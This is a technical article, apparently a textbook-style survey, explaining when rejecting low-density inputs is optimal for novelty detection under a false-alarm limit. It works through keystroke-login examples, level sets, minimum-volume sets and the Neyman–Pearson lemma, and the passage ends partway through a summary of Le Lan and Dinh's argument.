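# Rejecting low-density inputs under a fixed false-alarm rate: when it is optimal for novelty detection

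## Refusing unfamiliar inputs under a false-alarm limit

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the source that produced the training data. A detector learns only from legitimate, or normal, examples and has to refuse everything else without having seen any of it. Engineers use such detectors against network intruders, machine faults and spam. Depending on the application, the task is also called outlier detection, one-class classification or single-class classification. Most detectors refuse an input if the training data are sparse around it. But some legitimate inputs are unusual too, and an operator will tolerate only so many wrong refusals. Whether refusing inputs in sparse regions is the best strategy within that limit depends on where the novel inputs come from.

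A login system can check how a user types a password as well as what the password is. Over many logins, it records how long the user holds each key and how long the gaps between keys last. It should then admit the user and reject a thief who knows the password but types it with a different rhythm. *Keystroke Dynamics* provides a benchmark data set of timings for this task and evaluates 14 anomaly detectors on it, including some based on support vector machines, neural networks or fuzzy logic. The system has many recordings of the legitimate user but none of the thief, who has not yet tried to log in. Recordings of colleagues typing the same password would help a little, but the thief may type differently from them.

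The system makes a false alarm when it refuses its own user and a miss when it admits a thief. Only the false-alarm rate can be estimated from the available data. If the system refuses 40 of the user's 1,000 login attempts, the rate is about 4%, but there are no comparable records of thieves. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, describe the same problem in machine monitoring, where measurements of normal operation are easy to get but most possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them could wreck the machine or hurt its operators. Anyone can add a few outliers to a test set, but the measured accuracy then depends on which outliers they added and how many. The usual approach is therefore to cap the false-alarm rate, which the learner can check, and seek the fewest misses possible under that cap.

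(A warning about vocabulary: some authors call a false alarm a "false positive", since the alarm went off. Khan and Madden use "positive" for the legitimate class, so their false positive is a miss.)

### The problem stated exactly

The formal version used here comes from *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010). Legitimate inputs come from the training distribution P, which gives input i probability p_i if there are finitely many possible inputs, or has density p(x) if inputs vary continuously. Novel inputs come from the query distribution Q, which has probabilities q_i or density q(x) and is unknown to the learner.

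A rejection rule r assigns each input x a probability r(x) that the detector refuses it. A hard rule uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so it always treats the same input the same way. A soft rule may also use probabilities in between. If r(x) = 1/2, the detector chooses at random each time it receives x, with equal chances of refusing and accepting it. According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson, earlier work on the problem had considered only hard rules.

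For any distribution D, the rejection rate of r on D is the average of r(x) over inputs from D. With finitely many inputs this is

ρ(r, D) = Σ d_i · r(i).

The false-alarm rate, or type I error, is ρ(r, P). The miss rate, or type II error, is 1 − ρ(r, Q). The operator sets a false-alarm limit δ, and a rule is valid if ρ(r, P) ≤ δ. Refusing inputs that have probability zero under P does not raise the false-alarm rate, so a sensible rule refuses all of them. The remaining decision is which other inputs to refuse.

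One gap remains. The learner is supposed to minimise the miss rate, but the miss rate depends on a Q that the learner has never seen. El-Yaniv and Nisenson close the gap by treating the problem as a game. They specify a collection of query distributions, the adversary's set. The learner commits to a rule, and then an adversary, who may know both P and the rule, picks the distribution from the set on which the rule refuses least. That smallest rejection rate is the rule's guarantee:

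guarantee of r = min ρ(r, Q), over all Q in the adversary's set.

The worst-case miss rate is one minus the guarantee, and an optimal rule is a valid rule with the largest guarantee. These definitions don't require a real opponent. An engineer who cannot predict which machine faults will occur may still want a guarantee that holds for the worst distribution in the set. If the set has only one member, Q is known, and the guarantee is the rejection rate on Q.

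El-Yaniv and Nisenson also assume at first that the learner knows P exactly, as if it had an infinite training sample. Real learners don't know P exactly, but the assumption separates choosing which rule to aim for from approximating that rule with a finite sample. It also gives limits that apply to real learners, because if no learner can beat a given miss rate with full knowledge of P, none can beat it with only a sample.

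### Five events and a budget of one eighth

A small example shows most of the behaviour that matters. Suppose the login system sorts typing rhythms into five events, numbered from the user's rarest to most common, and the false-alarm limit is δ = 1/8. The table gives P, one possible Q, and two rejection rules.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
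| Probability under Q | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Hard rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Only five hard rules stay within the false-alarm limit: refuse nothing, refuse event 1, refuse event 2, refuse both of these, or refuse event 3 alone. Any hard rule that refuses event 4 or 5 exceeds the limit. Soft rules are far more flexible. They can refuse even event 5, which makes up half of the user's logins, a quarter of the time, for a false-alarm rate of 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8.

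The hard rule in the table refuses events 1 and 2, so its false-alarm rate is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. On Q it refuses 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of the inputs, so its miss rate is 1/2. The soft rule refuses each of the first three events half of the time. Its false-alarm rate is 1/2 · (1/16 + 1/16 + 1/8) = 1/8, the same as the hard rule's. But on Q it refuses only 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 of the inputs and misses 5/8, so the hard rule is better against this particular thief.

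Now suppose there is a second possible thief, whose typing always produces event 3. The hard rule never refuses event 3, so it misses every attempt by this thief, while the soft rule misses half. If the adversary's set consists of the two thieves' query distributions, the hard rule has a guarantee of 0 and the soft rule has a guarantee of 3/8. The best guarantee any valid hard rule can achieve is 1/4, by refusing event 3 alone. The soft rule now does better than the hard rule, reversing their order in the table, although P and the budget are unchanged.

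El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe rejection as an investment. The learner has δ to spend. Event i costs p_i, and the learner may buy all of it or a fraction r(i). Each event later sells for q_i. In the first calculation, the hard rule spent 1/8 and got back 1/2. The return per unit spent on event i is the likelihood ratio q_i/p_i, which is 4 for events 1 and 2 in the table, 2 for event 3, and 1/4 for event 5. If the learner knew these returns, it could buy the events with the highest returns first, but it has to buy before the adversary announces the selling prices.

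### Why the share of novel inputs does not matter

A real stream mixes legitimate and novel inputs, and the operator seldom knows the proportions. Suppose that a share γ of the inputs comes from P and the rest from Q. The share of all inputs that the detector gets wrong is then

γ · ρ(r, P) + (1 − γ) · (1 − ρ(r, Q)).

The best rule does not depend on γ. If a soft rule's false-alarm rate is below δ, the learner can raise r(x) somewhere, and doing so never lowers the rejection rate on Q. The search can therefore be limited to soft rules whose false-alarm rate is exactly δ. For all of these, the first term of the total error equals γδ and the second is the miss rate times a positive constant, so the rule with the lowest miss rate also has the smallest total error for any γ.

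In the example with the first Q, the hard rule gets 31.25% of inputs wrong at γ = 1/2 and the soft rule gets 37.5% wrong. At γ = 0.99 the gap is smaller, but the hard rule still does better, with 12.875% wrong against 13% for the soft rule.

Hard rules complicate this slightly because they cannot always reach the false-alarm limit exactly. If δ were 0.1 instead of 1/8, the highest false-alarm rate of any valid hard rule in the example would be 1/16. Hard rules for other distributions can fall short of the limit by different amounts, and then a comparison of their total errors could depend on γ. But El-Yaniv and Nisenson seek the valid rule with the fewest misses, not the smallest total error, so their problem does not involve γ.

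γ does matter when choosing δ. At γ = 0.99, a detector that refuses nothing gets 1% of inputs wrong, far fewer than either rule in the table. An operator who minded both kinds of error equally would therefore never set δ to 1/8. That limit makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it may well be when a miss lets a thief into someone's account. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that a learner who wants to minimise a weighted sum of the two errors can still use their formulation, by searching for the δ whose solution gives the smallest sum. One can also fix the share of intruders to be caught and minimise false alarms.

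### Novel inputs and ambiguous inputs

A classifier may refuse an input because the input is novel or because it is unclear which known class the input belongs to. The classic treatment of the second case is Chow's (1970) *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which describes an optimum rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the refusal rate rises. In the cost-based model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces back to Chow, the classifier may abstain in uncertain cases to minimize expected loss. The resulting rule refuses an input if its most probable class is not probable enough. The model assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so ambiguity is the only possible ground for refusal.

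Khan and Madden give an example in which that supposition fails. A classifier trained to separate fruit from vegetables will label a cat as one or the other, perhaps with great confidence, so a novel input may not look ambiguous. A tomato, by contrast, is familiar but ambiguous if the training set contains many tomatoes that half of the labellers marked as fruit and half as vegetables.

The two criteria can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line, with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. At x = 0 each class has probability exactly 1/2, so Chow's rule refuses this input before any other. Yet the combined density of the two classes, p(x), peaks at 0, with a value of about 0.24. At x = 10 the odds in favour of the right-hand class are e^20 to 1, so Chow's rule accepts the input. The density there is about 5 × 10^−19, so a detector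 that refuses low-density inputs would refuse x = 10 and keep x = 0.

In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson named the two kinds of refusal "ambiguity reject" and "distance reject". A system may need both. The budget δ and the query distribution Q are part of distance reject. Class labels are not, since P covers all the legitimate classes together.

### How the standard rule became standard

Statisticians were discarding outlying measurements long before the term "novelty detection" was in use. Grubbs called the problem an old one in 1950, in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, though El-Yaniv and Nisenson start their history with his 1969 article. In *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, a 1974 army report with the same title as that article, Grubbs works through ten breaking strengths of copper wire. The highest, 596 pounds, lies 2.39 sample standard deviations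 above the mean of 575.2. The highest value in a sample of ten from a normal distribution lies that far above the mean less than 5% of the time, so the measurement warrants investigation. Grubbs explains the significance level as the risk of rejecting a good observation, which is close to what δ measures, and recommends a low level such as 1%. However, he tests a value that is already in the sample, while a novelty detector judges inputs that arrive later.

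In 1975 Minter, whom Khan and Madden credit with the term "single-class classification", wanted to identify a crop such as wheat in multispectral data using labelled examples of that crop only. His rule accepts x if γp(x) is at least half the density of the whole mixed stream at x. The rule requires knowledge of γ and of the mixed stream, so El-Yaniv and Nisenson regard it as a modified two-class problem. The methods that made the field popular came around 2000 and need neither. Tax and Duin fitted the smallest sphere that holds nearly all of the training points. Schölkopf and colleagues mapped the points into another space and separated them from the origin with a hyperplane. Dozens more methods followed, and nearly all of them find where the training data are dense and refuse inputs that fall elsewhere.

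In 2006, El-Yaniv and Nisenson objected in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* that this work had addressed the statistical question of how to keep false alarms within δ given a finite sample, but had skipped the more basic question of whether low-density inputs are the right ones to refuse. They wrote that most or all papers had adopted the strategy of refusing such inputs, but "nowhere in the literature could we find a formal justification". They supplied a partial one, showing that refusing the least probable inputs first is the best a hard rule can do in the worst case if the adversary's set meets certain conditions.

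## Low-density rejection, density level sets and minimum-volume sets

The detector that El-Yaniv and Nisenson set out to justify can be described as rejecting the least probable inputs up to the false-alarm limit, accepting every input whose density reaches some threshold, or accepting the smallest region that holds enough of the legitimate inputs. For a smooth distribution such as the normal, a short proof shows that all three descriptions give the same detector. They can differ if P has only a few events, or if its density is constant over some region.

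### Definitions

El-Yaniv and Nisenson define low-density rejection for finitely many events. They call a rule monotone if it never gives an event a higher chance of refusal than it gives a less probable one. Low-density rejection is a monotone hard rule with the highest false-alarm rate such a rule can have without exceeding δ. In the five-event example with δ = 1/8, it refuses events 1 and 2. Refusing event 3 alone would also give a false-alarm rate of δ, but that rule isn't monotone because it accepts two rarer events.

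A density level set contains all inputs whose density is at least a threshold t > 0:

L(t) = {x : p(x) ≥ t}.

The detector accepts L(t) and rejects everything else, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − P(L(t)). Raising t shrinks the accepted set and raises this rate. To reach the false-alarm limit δ exactly, the engineer needs a t for which P(L(t)) = 1 − δ.

A minimum-volume set is a solution of the problem

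minimise volume(S) subject to P(S) ≥ 1 − δ,

where S can be any measurable set. Volume means length on a line and area in a plane, but Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, allow other ways of measuring size too. They call the chosen one the reference measure. With finitely many events, for example, it could simply count them.

The operator has to supply t for a level set and δ for a minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak prefer to fix the mass, since the density is unknown and its values depend on how one scales volume. If the login system records key holds in milliseconds instead of seconds, every density value falls by a factor of 1,000 and t has to fall with it, while the minimum-volume set still contains the same key holds. (A change of scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others can change the set.)

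### Why a level set has the smallest volume

Suppose that L = L(t) has probability exactly 1 − δ under P, and let S be any other set with at least that probability. The region that L and S share adds the same amount to both volumes, so the volumes can differ only because of L∖S, the part of L outside S, and S∖L, the part of S outside L.

Since S holds at least as much of P as L does, P(L∖S) ≤ P(S∖L). The density is at least t everywhere in L∖S, so this region holds at least t times its volume. In S∖L the density is below t, so that region holds at most t times its volume. Together,

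t · volume(L∖S) ≤ P(L∖S) ≤ P(S∖L) ≤ t · volume(S∖L).

Dividing by t gives volume(L∖S) ≤ volume(S∖L), and hence volume(L) ≤ volume(S). A set that leaves out part of the dense region has to make up the lost mass from sparser regions, where the same mass takes up more volume.

L has finite volume, at most 1/t, because its density is at least t throughout and its mass can't exceed 1. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) uses the same bound. The argument also shows that any other minimum-volume set can differ from L only by a region of zero volume, such as a few single points. If S∖L has positive volume, the last inequality is strict and S is larger than L.

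The proof does not require p to be continuous or to have a single peak. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, state that level sets are minimum-volume sets for any density. Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues, in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, prove this and show when the converse is true.

### The normal distribution

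Let P be the standard normal distribution and δ = 0.05. The density falls with distance from zero, so every level set is an interval centred at zero. The level set that holds 95% of P is [−1.96, 1.96], with a volume of 3.92. Its threshold is the density at ±1.96, about 0.058.

The interval (−∞, 1.645] also contains 95% of P's probability, so a detector that accepts it has the same false-alarm rate. But the interval has infinite volume. The detector accepts −10, where the density is below 10^−22, and rejects 1.7, where the density is about 0.09.

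As a less extreme example, the interval [−2.326, 1.751] excludes 1% of P on the left and 4% on the right, and its length is 4.077. Moving the left end inwards to exclude another 0.1% of P shortens the interval by about 0.036. Recovering the same mass at the right end, where the density is higher, adds only about 0.012. Repeating such exchanges shortens the interval until the densities at the two ends are equal, at ±1.96.

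The cost of a lower false-alarm limit rises quickly:

| δ | Accepted interval | Threshold t | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.674 | 0.318 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | ±1.645 | 0.103 | 3.29 |
| 0.05 | ±1.960 | 0.058 | 3.92 |
| 0.01 | ±2.576 | 0.014 | 5.15 |
| 0.001 | ±3.291 | 0.0018 | 6.58 |

Near any row, accepting a little more of P's mass adds about 1/t times as much volume. This factor is about 17 at δ = 0.05 and over 500 at δ = 0.001. Clémençon and Thomas call the graph of volume against accepted mass a mass-volume curve, and use it to judge scores that rank inputs by how abnormal they are. No score has a lower curve than the density itself. Any strictly increasing function of the density, such as its logarithm, has the same curve, because the accepted sets depend only on how the score ranks the inputs.

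That order also gives a way to apply the rule without finding t. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, calculate a p-value for each input. In the simplest version, the p-value is the share of P with density no higher than the input's, and the detector refuses the input if its p-value is below δ. For the standard normal at δ = 0.05, the detector refuses an input of 2.5, which has a p-value of about 0.012, and accepts an input of 1.5, which has a p-value of about 0.13.

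### Quantiles for regions

The infinite interval (−∞, 1.645] is a poor minimum-volume set, but its endpoint is the ordinary 95% quantile of the normal distribution. Both ideas fit one definition. Einmahl and Mason (1992), in *Generalized Quantile Processes*, introduced quantiles for data with several dimensions, based on a class of sets. Polonik (1997), in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, writes their quantile function as

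V(α) = inf {λ(C) : P(C) ≥ α},

where C ranges over the chosen class and λ(C) is the size of C. If the class contains only half-lines (−∞, x] and the size of a half-line is its endpoint x, then V(0.95) = 1.645. If it contains all intervals and size means length, V(0.95) = 3.92. Polonik studies the case in which size is volume and calls the sets that attain the minimum minimum-volume sets.

Polonik's paper traces minimum-volume sets to earlier work, although Thomas and colleagues credit Polonik with introducing them. In 1972 Andrews and colleagues estimated the centre of a sample by averaging the points inside a minimum-volume interval. In the late 1970s Sager worked with convex sets in the plane, and in 1986 Rousseeuw used ellipsoids to get estimates of location and spread that a few bad measurements would not ruin. These researchers used the sets to describe a sample and did not examine what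 a detector built from them would miss.

The choice of class matters more if P has several peaks. Suppose half of the legitimate inputs come from a normal distribution with mean −4 and half from one with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. At δ = 0.05 the level set consists of two intervals, [−5.96, −2.04] and [2.04, 5.96], with a total length of 7.84. The detector rejects an input of 0, even though 0 is the mean of P, because the density there is about 0.00013, which is below the threshold of 0.029.

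The shortest single interval that holds 95% of this P is [−5.645, 5.645], with a length of 11.29. It includes the nearly empty gap between the peaks, so searching only among intervals gives a set that isn't a level set. Polonik calls the assumption that the class of candidate sets contains the level sets "crucial". He also uses the reduction in volume from allowing two intervals instead of one as a test, because a substantial reduction means P probably has more than one peak.

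When the limit δ is below about 0.00007, the threshold is lower than the density at 0, so the detector accepts the whole gap and the two pieces merge.

### Flat regions

Every level set is a minimum-volume set for the mass it holds, but a minimum-volume set need not be a level set. Suppose P has density 0.9 on [0, 1] and 0.1 on [1, 2]. With δ = 0.05, a minimum-volume set must contain all of [0, 1], which holds 90% of the mass, and enough of [1, 2] to supply another 5%. Any half of [1, 2] is enough, whether it is one interval or many scattered pieces, and the total volume is always 1.5.

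The level sets here don't allow that choice. A threshold of 0.1 or less accepts the whole range from 0 to 2, and a higher one accepts at most the first stretch, which gives a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. So the only level-set detector within the limit rejects nothing between 0 and 2 and uses none of the allowed 5%.

Scott and Nowak give a general description of how much freedom there is. According to a lemma that they state without proof, there is a threshold γ such that every minimum-volume set G satisfies

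{x : p(x) > γ} ⊂ G ⊂ {x : p(x) ≥ γ}.

Apart from regions of zero volume, G must accept every point where the density exceeds γ and reject every point where it is below γ, so it can differ from a level set only where the density equals γ. In the example, γ is 0.1, and G can vary only within the second stretch. The lemma follows from the chain of inequalities in the earlier proof, with L taken to be any set of mass 1 − δ that contains all points denser than γ and none sparser. A set S can have the same volume as L only if every inequality is an equality, which requires the density to equal γ almost everywhere in L∖S and S∖L.

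Clémençon and Thomas rule out the problem by assuming that the density is bounded and has no flat parts, so that the inputs with any given positive density have total probability zero. The minimum-volume set is then unique, apart from regions of zero volume, and has probability exactly 1 − δ under P. This assumption is sufficient but stronger than necessary for a single δ. In the example, the first stretch alone is the unique minimum-volume set at δ = 0.1, even though the density has flat parts.

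The volume criterion doesn't help the operator choose between the halves of the second stretch. Either choice gives the same volume and false-alarm rate, but the two choices let different novel inputs through.

### Atoms and leftover budget

Hard rules can't always use the whole false-alarm limit. In the five-event example with δ = 0.1, events 1 and 2 have probability 1/16 each, so low-density rejection can refuse only one of them and leaves 0.0375 of the limit unused.

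Under the definition, a detector can refuse either one of the two tied events, so there are two low-density rules. A threshold can't separate the two events. If t is at most 1/16, the level set contains all five events, and if t is any higher, the detector refuses both tied events and exceeds the false-alarm limit. The p-value rule also accepts both, because each has a p-value of 0.125, which is above 0.1. A soft rule could treat them alike by refusing each with probability 0.8, for a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1.

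Ties can matter even when no budget is left over. In an example from El-Yaniv and Nisenson, five events have probabilities 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, and δ is again 0.1. Low-density rejection rejects the first two events and either one of the tied events, so its false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1. If novel inputs produce one of the tied events more often than the other, rejecting that event catches more of them, but the learner cannot tell from P which event it is.

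A minimum-volume set can also differ here from the set that low-density rejection accepts. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider three events with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, with the same δ. Low-density rejection rejects only the rarest event, which leaves 0.04 of the allowed false-alarm rate unused. Rejecting only the second event is also valid and leaves 0.01 unused. If volume is the number of accepted events, both rules accept a set of volume 2, and no valid hard rule accepts fewer events. Both sets are therefore minimum-volume sets, even though the second rule excludes the event with probability 0.09 and includes the less probable event with probability 0.06.

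No threshold γ fits that set, so Scott and Nowak's lemma fails here, although they state it for a general reference measure. It holds for length, area and any other measure under which a region can be cut into pieces of any smaller size. A count of events doesn't allow this, because only a soft rule can accept half an event.

Continuous measurements can contain atoms too. Suppose a sensor legitimately reports the code 99 in 30% of readings and otherwise gives a value from the standard normal distribution. The code has positive probability but zero length, so P has no density with respect to length, and a level set in the usual sense doesn't exist. The minimum-volume problem still has a solution. At δ = 0.05, the detector accepts the point 99, which adds no length, and the interval from −1.80 to 1.80, which contains the remaining 65% of P required to reach 95%.

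### Excess mass

One can also recover level sets by putting a price on volume. The excess mass of a set S at level t is

P(S) − t · volume(S).

Tsybakov (1997), in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, credits Hartigan (1987) and Müller and Sawitzki (1991) with using this quantity to estimate level sets. If P has a density p, the excess mass equals the integral of p(x) − t over S. Including a region where the density exceeds t raises the integral, and including one where it is below t lowers it, so L(t) maximizes the excess mass. Points where the density equals t add nothing, so any part of a flat region at that level can again be included or left out.

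For the standard normal and t = 0.058, the excess mass of [−1.96, 1.96] is about 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72. The shorter interval [−1, 1] subtracts less for volume but loses too much mass, so its excess mass is only 0.57. The longer interval [−3, 3] contains nearly all the mass of P but also includes more of the low-density regions, which reduces its excess mass to 0.65.

Excess mass gives another proof that level sets have minimum volume. Since L(t) has the largest excess mass, any set S satisfies

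t · (volume(S) − volume(L(t))) ≥ P(S) − P(L(t)).

If S holds at least as much of P as L(t) does, the right-hand side is at least zero, so S can't be smaller than L(t). If S is no larger than L(t), the left-hand side is at most zero, so S can't hold more of P. A level set is therefore the smallest set for its mass and holds the most mass for its size.

The parameter t connects the two problems. For a given distribution, fixing the false-alarm rate δ determines t, and vice versa. Excess mass is useful in practice because a learner can estimate it for a candidate set by counting sample points and measuring volume, without estimating the density first.

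### The support as a limiting case

Inputs outside the support of P, where the density is zero, never belong to L(t), since t is positive. A minimum-volume set can't include a positive-volume region of such inputs either, because removing the region would reduce the set's volume without losing any mass.

In the limit as δ and t go to zero, the detector rejects only these inputs, so its accepted set is the support of P. Learning this set from data is called support estimation. Polonik describes it as the case α = 1, where the accepted set must contain all of P's probability mass. Tsybakov describes it as the limit of level sets as the threshold goes to zero, and mentions earlier work that used it to detect abnormal behaviour in a system.

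A detector that accepts the support of P raises no false alarms, but it may catch very few novelties. The support of a normal distribution is the whole line, so the detector refuses nothing. Tsybakov notes that looking for level sets is sometimes better than looking for supports, because it avoids the effect of outliers. The user of the login system may occasionally stop halfway through the password to answer the phone. These pauses belong to the support however rare they are, and a thief may pause for just as long. A level set at a small positive δ can leave such pauses out. Support estimation is more useful when legitimate inputs have firm limits. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the detector refuses everything outside that interval.

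## Which novel inputs low-density rejection is best at catching

The definition of a minimum-volume set uses only P and a way of measuring volume, but how many novel inputs the detector catches also depends on Q. If the learner knows Q exactly, a classical lemma gives the best rule. We can then ask for which Q that rule is the same as low-density rejection.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson published the lemma in 1933. It concerns a rule r* that, for some number k ≥ 0, refuses x whenever q(x) > k · p(x) and accepts x whenever q(x) < k · p(x). When q(x) = k · p(x), r* may refuse with any probability. If the false-alarm rate of r* is exactly δ, then no valid rule, hard or soft, refuses more of Q.

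To prove this, let r be any other valid rule and consider the product

[r*(x) − r(x)] · [q(x) − k · p(x)].

Where q(x) > k · p(x), r*(x) is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where q(x) < k · p(x), r*(x) is 0, so neither factor is positive. Everywhere else the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all inputs gives

ρ(r*, Q) − ρ(r, Q) ≥ k · [ρ(r*, P) − ρ(r, P)] = k · [δ − ρ(r, P)] ≥ 0.

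The best rule therefore rejects the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). In the investment analogy, this ratio is the return, and k is the lowest return the learner accepts.

In the five-event example with δ = 1/8 and k = 3, r* is the hard rule that rejects events 1 and 2, so no valid rule can catch more than half of Q. With δ = 3/16 and k = 2, r* also rejects event 3 half the time and catches 5/8 of Q, while no hard rule within the same false-alarm limit catches more than half.

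When P has atoms, the best hard rule for a known Q can differ from the best soft one in more than leaving the remainder of the budget unused, which El-Yaniv and Nisenson remark is the only difference. In the earlier three-event example, with P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85) and δ = 0.1, let Q = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The best hard rule refuses event 2 and catches 40% of Q, whereas refusing event 1, which has the highest likelihood ratio, catches only 30%. The best soft rule refuses event 1 always and event 2 four times in nine, which catches about 48%. For continuous inputs whose likelihood ratio has no ties, r* is a hard rule that uses the whole budget, so the best hard and soft rules perform equally well.

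### Uniform and lenient query distributions

Suppose Q is uniform, with constant density u, over a bounded region that contains all of P. The likelihood ratio is then u/p(x), which is highest where p(x) is lowest, so rejecting inputs whose ratio is above k means rejecting those where p(x) is below u/k. Low-density rejection is therefore the Neyman–Pearson rule for a uniform Q, provided that its false-alarm rate can exactly equal the allowed rate.

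When Q is uniform, an accepted set S inside the region has a miss rate of u · volume(S), so minimizing the volume also minimizes the miss rate.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson use the uniform case to turn novelty detection into ordinary classification, by training a classifier to separate legitimate inputs from artificial uniform ones. If the two kinds are equally common, an input x is legitimate with probability p(x)/(p(x) + u), which rises with p(x). Rejecting the share δ of legitimate inputs with the lowest probability therefore recovers a density level set. Spreading the artificial inputs over a wider region lowers u, which changes the probabilities but not their order.

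Q need not be uniform for this to work. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call a query distribution lenient if the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) never increases as p(x) increases. To see why this is enough, suppose low-density rejection accepts the inputs with density at least t and has exactly the allowed false-alarm rate. Let k be the highest likelihood ratio among the accepted inputs. Every rejected input has a lower density, so its ratio is at least k, and the lemma applies.

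The table compares low-density rejection with the best rule for four query distributions. P is the standard normal distribution and δ = 0.05, so low-density rejection rejects inputs outside [−1.96, 1.96].

| Query distribution Q | Best rule refuses | Share of Q caught by the best rule | Share caught by low-density rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | x outside ±1.96 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
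| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | x outside ±1.96 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | x above 1.645 | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1/2 | x within ±0.063 | 10.0% | 0.009% |

(P extends slightly beyond ±10, where the uniform density is zero, but the mass there is too small to affect the figures.)

The normal distribution with standard deviation 2 is lenient, although its density peaks at 0, just like that of P. Novel inputs may be most common where legitimate inputs are, as long as the novel inputs are spread more widely. Low-density rejection is the best rule for this distribution, but it still misses two thirds of the novel inputs.

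If the mean of Q is 3, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with x. The best detector accepts (−∞, 1.645], so all its false alarms fall in the right-hand tail. Low-density rejection places half its false alarms in the left-hand tail, where almost no novel inputs fall. Its detection rate is only six percentage points lower, and it protects against a mistake about the direction of the shift. If the mean were −3 instead, the one-sided detector would catch about two novel inputs in a million, while low-density rejection would still catch 85.1%.

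The loss is much larger when Q is more concentrated than P. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with the three-event P above and Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97). Low-density rejection rejects event 1 and catches 1% of Q. Rejecting event 2 instead catches 2%, and a soft rule that rejects only event 3, as often as the false-alarm rate allows, catches about 11%.

Low-density rejection is the best rule against every lenient distribution if its false-alarm rate can exactly equal the allowed rate, so a learner who knows that Q is lenient does not need to know which lenient distribution it is. A mixture of lenient distributions is also lenient, because its likelihood ratio is a weighted average of ratios that never increase with p. With atoms and hard rules, the guarantee can fail. For example, Q = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) is lenient, but low-density rejection catches 30% of it while another hard rule catches 40%.

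### The reference measure is an assumption about Q

"Uniform" is defined only relative to a way of measuring volume. Suppose an engineer gives each point x a weight m(x) and measures the size of a region by its total weight. The density of P with respect to this reference measure is p(x)/m(x). Low-density rejection then rejects the inputs with the lowest p(x)/m(x), which are those with the highest m(x)/p(x). By the lemma, this is the best rule against a Q whose density is proportional to m.

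Choosing a reference measure thus amounts to choosing a query distribution Q. With constant weights, the assumed Q is uniform. If the weights equal p(x), the assumed Q is P itself, and the density is 1 everywhere. No probability distribution is uniform over an unbounded line, but one that is uniform over a long enough interval gives almost the same rule as ordinary length.

The choice is easy to overlook because the units of measurement usually determine it. Let Y be how long a user holds down a key, divided by that user's median hold time, and suppose that X = ln Y has a standard normal distribution. A detector can use either X or Y, which contain the same information because Y = e^X.

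At δ = 0.05, the minimum-volume set for X is again [−1.96, 1.96]. The density of Y at y = e^x is the density of X at x divided by e^x, because the exponential function stretches the line by that factor. It is therefore proportional to

exp(−x²/2 − x), which is proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2).

The level sets of Y's density, written in terms of X, are intervals centred at −1. The one that holds 95% of P runs from −3.65 to 1.65, which in terms of Y is [0.026, 5.19], with length 5.16. The detector that uses X accepts [0.14, 7.10] in terms of Y. This interval has length 6.96, so it is no longer the smallest set that holds 95% of P.

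| Input | Y | Detector using X | Detector using Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1.8 | 6.05 | accepts | refuses |
| X = −3 | 0.050 | refuses | accepts |

Each detector refuses 5% of legitimate inputs, but about half of the inputs that one refuses are accepted by the other. Both model P correctly, but each suits a different distribution Q of thieves' inputs. If Q is uniform in X on [−10, 10], the detector using X misses 19.6% of them and the one using Y misses 26.5%. If Q is uniform in Y between 0 and 100, the detector using X misses 7.0% and the one using Y misses 5.2%. A Q that is uniform in Y has a density proportional to e^x in X, so it contains few very short holds, and the detector using Y would catch few thieves by refusing them.

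In a third description, no input has lower density than any other. Let U = Φ(X), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. U is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Every set that holds 95% of P then has volume 0.95, so volume doesn't distinguish them. A query distribution Q that is uniform in U is the same as P, so every rule with a 5% false-alarm rate catches exactly 5% of Q.

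The likelihood ratio q/p stays the same when we move from X to Y, because the move divides p and q at each point by the same factor. An engineer who states Q in one description and converts it correctly therefore gets the same Neyman–Pearson rule in every other description.

### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

The dependence on coordinates is the basis of a general criticism by Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Other researchers had found that neural density models trained on one set of images could fail to flag images from another, and many blamed errors in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect density would not remove the problem. Their argument has five steps:

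1. Suppose the detector knows the density of P exactly.
2. An input is only a representation of some underlying object, and being normal or anomalous is a property of the object. A photograph of a cat, for example, also depends on the lighting and the camera.
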